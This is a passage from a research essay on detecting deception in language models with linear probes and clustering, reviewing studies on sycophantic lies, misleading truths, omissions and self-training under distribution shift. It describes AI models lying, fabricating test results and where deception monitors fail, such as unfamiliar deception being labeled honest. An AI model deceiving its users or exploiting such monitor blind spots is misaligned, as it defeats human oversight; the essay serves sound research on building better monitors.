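A simpler explanation for the Gemma result may be that the region contains the model's "Yes" answers in general. The correct answer to every question in these plots was "No", so every suspect answer was a "Yes". Researchers could check this by finding where the plot places cases in which the model wrongly answered "Yes" both times. The suspect answers also may not be deceptive. A model that loses track of a long chain could still get a short one right, and the study acknowledges that such inconsistency doesn't prove deception by itself.

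Even with reliable labels, a two-dimensional plot is also weak evidence about a density gap. Coloring the dots by label can make a boundary look like a gap, as on the evenly covered sheet of red and blue dots. Overlapping dots can hide how mixed a region is. If 30% of the answers in Gemma's region were suspect, a majority vote would still label the whole region honest.

A plot can also hide a real gap. Suppose honest and deceptive activations are six units apart in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. If the classes are the same size, the density halfway between them is about 2% of its peak. The total variance in that direction is 1 + 0.25 × 36 = 10. Now suppose topic and writing style each vary in other directions with a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. A plot of the first two principal components would then show topic and style, with honest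 and deceptive points mixed together.

An empty band on a plot of principal components is also empty in the full space, at least among the sampled points, but with few points some bands will be empty by chance. A better check is to choose a direction using part of the data, then see whether the remaining points' scores along it form two humps. Using the same data for both steps would prove little, because when there are fewer points than dimensions, the points nearly always appear to form two groups along some direction.

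### Compact honesty, scattered deception

Honest replies could form one compact cluster with deceptive ones scattered around it, since a model has many more ways to mislead than to report what it believes. Smith and colleagues describe the easiest case for a detector as a model with a single feature that is active whenever the model deceives. At the other extreme, they imagine a model that is a huge table of stored replies. An observer could call some of the replies deceptive, but those replies would have no internal state in common.

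Some evidence suggests that honest behavior forms a compact cluster. In Mahadik and Skapars's plots, the harmless characters clustered more tightly than the harmful ones, and the model's default assistant character was close to the honest group. The blending experiment in *Think Before You Lie* also found that mixtures of honest states stayed honest, while many mixtures of deceptive states did not stay deceptive. Neither result comes from ordinary traffic, and the honest characters could cluster tightly because their job descriptions are similar.

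*Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) Alignment Project, includes a related conjecture about debates in which AI systems check each other's arguments against a set of rules. The conjecture is that truthful explanations occupy a smaller and more self-consistent region than deceptive ones, so the space of false arguments should shrink faster than the space of true ones as debaters add logically consistent rules. AISI lists this as an open question and asks for both a formal statement and an experiment. Because the conjecture is about arguments rather than activations, proving it wouldn't settle whether honest activations are compact.

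If deception is scattered, the cluster assumption can't help to identify it, because the assumption applies only to dense regions. But the operator could use anomaly detection, which learns what honest activations look like and flags anything too far from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the average honest activation and Σ describes how much honest activations vary in each direction. A given deviation counts for more in a direction where honest activations vary little. This approach needs only honest examples, which should be easier to collect than deceptive ones.

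In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several such methods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set (such as Alice) and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another (such as Bob). The detectors had labeled examples of correct behavior on easy questions and unlabeled examples of both behaviors on harder questions that used new names. The best detector looked for directions in which the unlabeled data varied more than the labeled data. Its average AUROC was 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral.

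Johnston and colleagues also fitted two bell-shaped clusters to the data, starting one from the trusted examples and the other from the unlabeled ones. This method is the closest to the cluster assumption, but it reached only 0.78 on Mistral. No detector worked on every model and task. On Llama, the average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were near chance.

The Bob behavior was a faulty rule rather than deception. The best detector had an AUROC on Llama of 0.81 when the rule gave the right answer and 0.77 when it didn't, so the detector was probably picking up which character the model was imitating and may not have been responding to errors.

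The unusual behavior was also common in the unlabeled data. In ordinary traffic, most unusual transcripts would be honest, so most alarms from an anomaly detector would be false.

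## Is deception one cluster or several?

The cluster assumption allows deception to fill several clusters, but an operator then has to find and label every one. Suppose 1,000 of a million transcripts are deceptive. If they form one pure cluster, labeling about 3,000 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of including at least one from it. If they split evenly into 16 clusters, the same chance of including at least one from every cluster takes about 92,000 labels. Smaller clusters are also harder to detect in unlabeled data. A bell-shaped cluster with 0.1% of the data has to be about 4.7 standard deviations from the main one to form its own peak, and a cluster one-sixteenth that size has to be about 5.3 away.

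Most research on this question counts directions rather than clusters, and the two counts can differ. For example, three kinds of deception could each form a pair of clusters on a flat plane, with the deceptive cluster directly above the honest one. If all the honest clusters are near the bottom and all the deceptive ones near the top, one horizontal line separates the two classes even though there are six clusters. Labels from a single kind of deception would then be enough to train a probe for all three. If each pair instead has its own orientation, a probe trained on one pair may fail on the others.

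### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of falsehood. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's activations for each of five types of true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical (whether an action is wrong). Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type and transferred well to the other four. The probe trained on definitional statements, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical ones. The probes also worked on most of the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging tests that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used.

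The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contains sycophantic lies. The team asked the model multiple-choice science questions to find out what it would answer on its own, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the matching honest example, the user has the same biography but prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

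Some of the replies counted as lies may be honest changes of mind. A model has some reason to defer to a Stanford physics professor, and Llama did so in only 8.5% of cases, less often when it was confident of its own answer. The results were similar when the team kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but a model can also be persuaded to abandon a correct belief. A probe for lies should not flag any replies where this happened.

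In the second dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues label the *true* statements as lies because they violate this expectation. Under the usual definition these labels are backwards, since a model that states what it believes isn't lying. A probe trained on them had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types. Reversing the labels would make that 0.72, so the probe had probably learned something about ordinary truth, but with the labels reversed. Jayabahu's game produced inversions similarly, because two meanings of a label agreed in one setting and conflicted in another. The inversion is therefore weak evidence that lies form separate clusters, and the failure on sycophancy matters more.

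A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset. So at least one direction ranks dishonest statements above honest ones in every domain, even though training on a single domain often doesn't find it.

An operator without labels would probably not have found it either. When the team plotted the two directions in which the activations varied most, true and false statements were mixed together. They take this as a sign that their datasets contain no obvious cues to which statements are true. The statements could still be separated by a gap that the plot doesn't show, but a method that looks for the most prominent division would miss it too.

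### Why some probes transfer

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In this study, the cosine was a mediocre guide to transfer, with an R² of 0.56 (R² is the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit explains). Another measure, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, had an R² of 0.98. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

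(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. The ordinary cosine gives every direction equal importance, including thousands in which the activations hardly vary and which therefore hardly affect the scores.

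For example, suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the two coordinates vary independently. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship with AUROC is so close to a straight line. They compare the old probe with a reference probe trained on the new data. Let s be the distance between the two classes' average scores under the old probe, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the classes are equally common, their scores follow bell curves and the reference probe separates them well, then

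AUROC = Φ(s/√2)  and  similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Both quantities rise steeply around s = 0 and level off at the extremes, so the curves nearly cancel and AUROC is roughly 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity. At s = 1, the similarity is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a similarity of only about 0.09, which means that the two probes' scores are almost unrelated.

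The relationship held across three models, several layers and tasks unrelated to truth, with an R² of at least 0.93 each time. But it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed, because the reference probe has to be trained on labels from the new setting. That probe already separates the new data almost perfectly, so matching it is nearly the same as matching the labels. In simulations, the fit also got worse when one class was rare, as deception usually is.

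### How different is sycophancy?

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC was 0.74 in the raw versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the chat versions. Qwen models showed the same change only when the team put a stronger penalty on large probe weights, so the effect is less certain there. If the effect is real, retraining a model can change how many kinds of deception a monitor has to learn separately.

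*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study looked at attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in 12 models. The heads that responded most to a user's false claim were largely the same as those that responded most to false statements on their own, with an overlap of 40% to 87%. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. Many of the same heads also mattered when a prompt told the model to lie.

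The two results are compatible because the same heads can write different things into the activations. When users stated opinions that had no right answer, many of the same heads responded, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Pandey also compared activations for users who were wrong with those for users who were right, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. A model could represent a user's mistake the same way it represents any false statement, but represent its own decision to go along with the mistake differently.

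Sycophancy may itself be several behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise each have their own directions in later layers, although the two kinds of agreement are entangled in early ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports that three proposed modes of sycophancy are perfectly linearly separable from layer 14 onward, while a text-only classifier was 57.8% accurate. The study used only 948 situations, so by Cover's theorem the separation may mean little unless it holds on new examples.

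### Matching probes to kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that operators should train a separate probe for each kind of deception they worry about. Their probes are trained on factual statements that follow either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of prompts, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while each of the other factors explained less than 3%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

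The prompts unsurprisingly matter most, because they define what the probe learns to detect. The percentages also depend on how widely the team varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. They interpret the result as evidence that probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent, but a probe could also be responding to the prompts' wording.

The team next wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives the average AUROCs.

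| Choice of probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The largest gain came on a test in which models face pressure to lie about facts they know. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on this test, while a probe trained on prompts about giving convenient but inaccurate answers reached 0.697.

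Some of the gain in the last row must be luck, because the team chose each winner using the same data on which they report its score. The smallest dataset has 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of this size, the best would score about 0.13 above their average. The real bias should be smaller, because the probes all score the same replies and so share some of their errors, and because most of the datasets are larger.

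Natarajan and colleagues offer two replies. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception, which let them choose the matching probe in advance. That probe beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on eight. Part of the gain is therefore probably real, but the first check uses labels from the target dataset, and the second assumes that the operator knows what kind of deception to expect.

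The 16 probes may also represent far fewer than 16 kinds of deception. The team grouped them by the correlation between their scores, which for linear probes is the same as Mahalanobis similarity. The deception probes fell into four groups. In the tightest group, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, so they were nearly interchangeable.

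Even these groups may not correspond to kinds of deception. The "forgery" prompt asks for fabricated details or evidence, and the "counterfeit" prompt asks for fake sources or evidence. They mean almost the same thing, but forgery is in the tight group with white lies and counterfeit is in a group by itself. Wording could explain this split better than deceptive intent. The team also acknowledges that several of its test sets were easy for many of the probes, which suggests a shared signal.

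On average, these probes did much worse than ones trained on labels from the dataset itself, which had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The gap was smaller on a game in which the model tries to convince a user of something, where even the standard probe reached 0.984. Honest and deceptive replies were separable in almost every dataset, but without labels, even a good guess at the type of deception often wasn't enough to separate them as well.

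### Counting directions

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, found far more directions. They had Qwen 2.5 models and versions trained for reasoning argue for right and wrong answers to quiz questions, then trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. Next they removed the probe's direction from every activation and trained a new probe on what was left. With w scaled to length 1, the removal step is

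h′ = h − (w · h)w

The probes did no better than chance after about 20 rounds on a model with 3 billion parameters and after nearly 100 on the larger ones.

Every example comes from the same task, so these can't be 100 kinds of deception. Even two simple clusters can produce more than one direction. Suppose the average deceptive point is 2 units to the right of the average honest point and 2 units above it, and both clusters are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The best linear probe relies mostly on the horizontal coordinate, where the clusters overlap less, and is about 85% accurate. Removing its direction leaves most of the vertical difference, so a second probe is still about 62% accurate. In thousands of dimensions, this can continue for many rounds with only two clusters. If we instead removed the direction that runs from one average to the other,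 a second linear probe would do no better than chance.

For example, when Ying and colleagues used the same procedure on all their datasets combined, each of the first five directions worked well across every domain. Because these directions all detect the same kinds of falsehood, they aren't evidence that there are five kinds.

The number of clusters can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes almost always ranked false negated statements as truer than true ones. In the middle layers, the probes transferred well. A researcher who looked only at layer 7 might therefore conclude that affirmative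 and negated falsehoods need separate probes, even though a single probe handles both in the middle layers.

### Deception without lying

These counts would be incomplete if they left out deception that uses no false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception into fabrication, omission and true but misleading statements, and finds that current benchmarks overwhelmingly test fabrication.

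Berger first checked whether models can mislead without lying. Three models had to choose between an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that wasn't false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading option was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When told to deceive without lying and given two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral-7B chose it for only 22, fewer than random choice would give.

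Berger then trained probes on true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers in a short dialogue, and tested them on the three kinds of answer in the same format. The table shows the share of answers that each probe flagged.

| Model and training format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
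| Gemma, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes caught misleading truths more easily in dialogue, although they had trained only on true and false statements. Berger suggests that they may have picked up deceptiveness as well as falsehood. They may also have picked up irrelevance, since a remark about predators doesn't answer a question about a hippo's diet. The models only processed answers that Berger supplied, so the results concern how they represent misleading text. A model that chose to mislead someone might have different activations.

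If the same pattern holds in real traffic, a cluster identified by its lies would leave out many true but misleading statements. Those that fell in the honest cluster would be labeled honest by majority vote.

Omissions raise a similar problem. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared fabrications and omissions in Llama-3.1-70B, both when a prompt told the model to deceive and when it only gave the model a reason to. A probe trained to sort uninstructed replies into fabrications, omissions and honest replies correctly identified 93%, 77% and 95% of them, respectively, in the same setting. A probe trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. But the best probe trained on instructed examples to separate only deceptive from honest replies still had an AUROC of 0.918 on uninstructed ones.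 The model's fabrications and omissions therefore differ, but they seem to share a signal that a monitor could use.

As a remedy, Berger proposes probing for what the model represents its listener as believing, then comparing that with what the model itself represents as true. Suppose these were two coordinates, each either "true" or "false" for a given claim. Honest replies would occupy the two corners of a square where the coordinates match, and deceptive replies the two where they differ. No straight line can separate these two pairs of corners, so a linear probe would need an additional feature that combined the two beliefs. The cluster assumption would still hold, with two honest clusters and two deceptive ones.

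### One direction, separate clusters or a spectrum

The good transfer among the five types of truth and the success of joint training support one shared direction. Nyoma also interprets the transfer between models, languages and lie formats as a sign of a partly universal geometry, although shared prompt templates weaken part of that evidence. The failures on sycophancy and the many misleading truths that probes missed don't fit a single direction that any one dataset could reveal. Fully separate clusters don't fit well either, because many probes for supposedly different kinds of deception give nearly the same scores.

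Ying and colleagues propose that a model contains directions ranging from general to domain-specific. After removing the directions that worked across many domains, they could still train probes for single domains, but most of these probes performed near chance on other domains. They also erased everything that linearly predicted one type of truth. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some types and failed on others. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most weight.

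This reading fits the evidence best, but it is the most flexible. Almost any pattern of transfer is consistent with some mixture of general and specific directions, so an operator can't use the hypothesis to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of deception. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether even factual correctness has a single direction.

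The success of joint training is also weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems. Suppose there are three kinds of deception, each with its own coordinate. Deceptive examples of each kind are at +1 on that coordinate, honest ones are at −1, and both are at 0 on the other two. A probe trained on one kind does no better than chance on the other two. A probe trained on all three can learn the weights (1, 1, 1), which separate deceptive from honest examples perfectly even though the three kinds have no coordinate in common. But if a fourth kind had its own coordinate, this probe would give all its examples a score of 0 and couldn't tell the deceptive ones from the honest ones.

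Ying and colleagues consider the possibility that the general direction is a combination of specific ones that the model never uses as a unit. When they added directions to a smaller Llama's activations, most of the domain-specific ones made the model favor correct answers slightly more, while the general one made it favor them slightly less. A more direct test is to train a probe on every kind of deception except one, then try it on the kind left out. The probe would work there only if it had learned a truly shared direction rather than a combination. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector, and an operator can't label examples of a kind that nobody has noticed.

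## How does the cluster assumption fail when the data change?

Changes other than the appearance of an unnoticed kind of deception can also undo a good clustering. A few labels are enough when the labeled data, the unlabeled data and the data the monitor is later used on all come from the same distribution. Researchers in other areas of machine learning, mostly image classification, have studied what happens when this condition fails.

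### Four ways clusters can mislead

New clusters can appear. Suppose an operator has labeled an honest and a deceptive cluster of customer-service chats, then starts using the model to write code. Some coding transcripts falsely report that all tests passed, and these form their own cluster. If the operator gives each new transcript the label of the nearest known cluster, and the false reports lie nearer the honest chats, every false report gets the label "honest", even if the operator labels more customer-service chats.

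When the proportions of the classes change, the best threshold moves even if the clusters stay where they are. If honest and deceptive scores follow the two bell curves in Ben-David and colleagues' example, centered at −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0 when the classes are equally common. In a set of 100,000 transcripts of which only 1% are deceptive, that threshold catches about 840 of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts but also flags about 15,700 of the 99,000 honest ones. The threshold with the fewest errors is now 2.3, which catches only about 10% of the deceptive transcripts.

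Clusters can also move or merge. In the earlier example of quiz answers and sales reports, each setting had a gap, but the old boundary put every sales report on the deceptive side. If two clusters move close enough together, the dip in density between them disappears.

Finally, the most visible grouping may follow a feature unrelated to the label. Suppose honest chats are centered at (−5, −2) and deceptive chats at (−5, 2). An algorithm that looks for two clusters will separate them correctly. Then equal numbers of coding transcripts arrive, with the honest ones centered at (5, −2) and the deceptive ones at (5, 2). The same algorithm will now separate chats from code, because chats and code are 10 units apart, while the honest and deceptive groups are only 4 units apart. Each cluster is half deceptive, so labeling clusters by majority vote is no better than chance.

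### Self-training

An operator who can't afford to label the new data can try self-training. A classifier trained on the old labeled data predicts labels for the new data, and the operator trains a new classifier on these "pseudo-labels" as if they were correct.

For example, suppose honest scores lie between −4 and −2 and deceptive scores between 2 and 4, with the boundary at 0. Both clusters then move 1.5 to the right. The highest honest score is now −0.5 and the lowest deceptive score is 3.5, so the old boundary still labels everything correctly. Retraining puts the boundary at 1.5, halfway across the gap, where it would still label everything correctly after another move of the same size.

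If the clusters instead move by 4.5 in one step, every honest score lies between 0.5 and 2.5. The old classifier labels all the new data deceptive, and retraining can't correct this because none of the pseudo-labels are "honest".

### How far the data can move

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a guarantee for linear classifiers whose weight vectors have length at most 1/γ. Their loss is 1 for a point on the wrong side of the boundary, between 0 and 1 for a point on the right side but too close to the boundary, and 0 for a point on the right side and far enough away. The limit on length means that "far enough" is a distance of at least γ. The average loss is never lower than the error rate, because every misclassified point has a loss of 1.

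Suppose that moving each old point by at most ρ, without changing its label, turns the old data into the new data, and that ρ is less than γ. The operator then self-trains on n unlabeled points from the new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new classifier's loss on the new data is at most

2L / (1 − ρ/γ) + α* + (4B/γ + √(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n

Here L is the old classifier's loss on the old data, α* is the lowest loss any allowed linear classifier can achieve on the new data, and B is a limit on the typical length of the data vectors.

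The first term comes from wrong pseudo-labels. A point that ends up on the wrong side after moving at most ρ must already have been within ρ of the boundary or beyond it, so it contributed at least 1 − ρ/γ to the old loss. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is therefore at most L/(1 − ρ/γ). The factor of 2 arises because wrong pseudo-labels can both raise the measured loss of a good classifier and lower that of a bad one.

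When γ = 1, ρ = 0.2, L = 1%, α* = 0.5%, B = 10 and δ = 5%, the first term is 2.5%. With 20 million unlabeled transcripts, the last term is about 1% and the loss is at most 4%. With one million, the last term is 4.3% and the upper limit on the loss rises to 7.3%.

Even with unlimited unlabeled data, the bound in this example rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 20.5% and 52% over four updates, and exceeds 100% after a fifth. In general, Kumar and colleagues' bound for T updates grows as βᵀ⁺¹, where β = 2/(1 − ρ/γ).

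Smaller steps don't remove the problem, because each update can still multiply the loss by β, which is always at least 2. If the data move a total distance of 2γ in equal steps, two updates are too few for any guarantee. The bound on the loss is 216 times the initial loss after three updates, about 411 times after five and about 9,500 times after ten, plus the other terms.

Some of this growth can occur even with unlimited unlabeled data. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which an initial loss of 1% reaches at least 32% after 12 updates. Self-training can also double the loss when the data haven't changed. But the loss stays at zero if it starts there, the classes are perfectly separable with the required margin, and unlabeled data are unlimited.

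Clusters of a known shape can also keep the errors from compounding. Kumar and colleagues study two round, bell-shaped clusters whose centers move by at most an eighth of the smallest distance ever between them at each step. With unlimited unlabeled data and a good enough starting classifier, self-training recovers the best possible boundary every time if it limits how far the classifier can turn at each update.

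### Gradual changes and gradual mixtures

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and on portraits of high school seniors. The labeled digits were nearly upright, and the test digits were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The portrait task was to classify gender, using labeled photos from 1905–1935 and test photos from 1969–1973. Unlabeled images covered the angles and years in between.

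| Method | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on portraits |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Self-training step by step | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The large gain on digits depended on using hard pseudo-labels, which assign each example to a single class, instead of probabilities. In a second experiment on digits, this choice raised accuracy from 44.1% to 83.8%, though *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes it as a small modification of the loss. A classifier's output already matches its own probabilities, so training on them changes it little.

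In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the intermediate angles with a mixture of nearly upright and fully rotated digits and raised the share of fully rotated ones in 20 steps. Step-by-step self-training reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training in a single jump.

New kinds of work will often be mixed in with the work a monitor already covers. The share of coding transcripts might rise by only 1% a week, but each coding transcript is as far from the customer-service chats as it would be if all the coding transcripts had arrived on the same day. Slow growth in the new traffic is therefore no evidence that the theorem applies. The theorem also assumes that the share of deceptive transcripts stays constant. Checking how far each class has moved requires labels from the new data.

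### Unlabeled data from the wrong classes

In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to recognize six kinds of animal from 400 labeled images of each, plus unlabeled images from four classes. When enough of those four classes were not among the six animals, the classifiers could perform worse than ones trained without the unlabeled images. The team did not readjust the methods' settings for this test, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

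He, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* that many later tests of this kind kept the unlabeled set at a fixed size, so adding images from the wrong classes also removed images from the right ones. Oliver and colleagues' design has a similar problem, but that problem can't explain why their classifiers did worse than classifiers trained without unlabeled data.

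In a corrected test, He and colleagues kept all the useful unlabeled images and added images from five other classes. The classifier had 100 labels for five classes and was 61.7% accurate when trained on those labels alone.

| Method | No wrong-class images | All wrong-class images added |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| FixMatch | 61.2% | 36.5% |
| FreeMatch | 76.0% | 44.0% |

All three methods use pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own predictions treated as labels. FixMatch accepts a pseudo-label only if the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold, then trains the classifier to give the same answer on a heavily altered copy of the image. FreeMatch adjusts the threshold during training. It gained the most from clean unlabeled data and lost the most when the unlabeled data included the wrong classes, so results on clean data may be a poor guide to which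 method is safest.

FixMatch's accuracy also depended on which extra class the images came from. With a smaller number of images from just one extra class, it ranged from 50.4% to 71.0%. Some unfamiliar data therefore helped, but an operator who hasn't identified a new kind of transcript can't tell in advance whether it will help or hurt.

Unfamiliar data can also cause problems that accuracy on familiar classes doesn't measure. In *C-Score*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) added 50,000 images from other sources to 50,000 unlabeled images from ten familiar classes. Similar-looking images lowered the accuracy of FlexMatch, another variant of FixMatch, from 79.2% to 64.3%. Photos of house numbers barely changed FixMatch's accuracy, which went from 71.3% to 70.5%, but its predictions on the unlabeled data became concentrated in a few classes. Some concentration is expected, because the classifier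 has to assign the house numbers to the familiar classes. But the test set contained only images from those classes, so test accuracy couldn't show how the house numbers were classified. A monitor could similarly classify an unfamiliar kind of deception as honest while its accuracy on familiar kinds stays high.

One possible remedy is removing unfamiliar data before training. In *USE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the labeled examples and discarded the unlabeled ones it was most uncertain about. They used networks pretrained on large datasets, which makes the results more relevant to probes on language-model activations. On restaurant and business reviews mixed with film reviews or news articles, filtering changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. It helped more on images, though not with every method. For deception, filtering by uncertainty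 may remove the wrong examples. The classifier would confidently label a new kind of deception "honest" if it closely resembled honest behavior, so those examples would stay in the training data, while the filter might discard rare deceptive transcripts near the decision boundary.

### Shifts outside the laboratory

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested methods that use unlabeled data on eight datasets with more realistic changes, such as new hospitals, countries and wildlife cameras. Most methods did no better than ordinary training on the labeled data. The results for detecting tumors in tissue images from a new hospital show how much the choice of method mattered:

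| Method | Accuracy, original hospitals | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| Pseudo-Label | 91.3% | 67.7% |
| FixMatch | 91.3% | 71.0% |
| Noisy Student | 93.2% | 86.7% |
| SwAV | 92.3% | 91.4% |

Hospitals stain tissue differently, so color is a nuisance feature here. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch looked slightly better than ordinary training on the original hospitals but did much worse on the new one. The exact differences are uncertain because results on the new hospital varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of about 7 to 8 points for ordinary training and Pseudo-Label.

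Noisy Student is also a form of self-training, but it finishes training one classifier before using its pseudo-labels to train the next. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constantly updating the pseudo-labels, as Pseudo-Label and FixMatch do, may be harmful. SwAV first learns to put altered copies of an image in the same cluster, then trains on the labels. Its success shows that clustering can work across a real shift. But the alterations included color changes, which trained the network to ignore much of the difference in staining. For deception, researchers would need ways to change everything about a transcript except whether it is deceptive. On the two text datasets, where the team used no such alterations, none of the methods clearly beat ordinary training.

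Labels from the new setting improved accuracy far more than unlabeled data did. In a task that classified land use from satellite images, a model with ordinary training was 34.8% accurate in the worst region, and the best method using unlabeled images reached 37.8%. Training on the true labels of those images gave 58.7%.

A better algorithm may not remove the risk. Mey and Loog describe a proof by Krijthe and Loog that, for a broad family of classifiers, there is always some labeling of the unlabeled data for which a semi-supervised method does worse on that data than its supervised counterpart. That labeling may be unlikely in practice, but ruling it out requires either some labels or an assumption about the data.

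### Rare threats

Security researchers face a problem much like deception detection, because unlabeled data are plentiful, labels are expensive and real threats are rare. In *SemiScope*, Shu, Xia and He (2026) tested semi-supervised methods on five security datasets in which 12% to 20% of the examples were threats. They warn, citing earlier work, that ambiguous examples tend to get the majority label, so pseudo-labels can make the rare class even rarer. In the bell-curve example, the threshold with the fewest errors labels about 90% of the deceptive transcripts as honest, and the next classifier would learn from those labels.

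With labels for 10% of the training data, standard self-training caught only 31.6% of attacks in one network-intrusion dataset, at a false-positive rate of 13.2%. On the other four datasets it caught between 78% and 96%. Shu and colleagues then used an automated search to adjust the whole system, which raised the share of attacks caught on the first dataset to 57.9% but also raised the false-positive rate to 39.4%. AUROC rose only from 0.619 to 0.648, so most of the extra detections came from flagging more traffic overall, both attacks and normal activity.

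The best threshold was also below the usual default of 0.5 in 99% of the runs with the automated search, and it averaged 0.20. Choosing a threshold this way requires labeled validation data with enough threats to measure recall. The study didn't compare self-training with a classifier trained on the same 10% of labels alone, so we can't tell whether the unlabeled data helped or hurt.

These datasets had no deliberate shift between training and testing. Threats made up at least 10% of the data, which is at least 100 times the rate of deception if one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive.

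### What a deception monitor should expect

A deception monitor's labeled examples will usually come from tests in which researchers elicited the deception. Once deployed, the monitor is therefore likely to have to detect deception that is rare, of kinds missing from those examples, and in data that differ from the test data.

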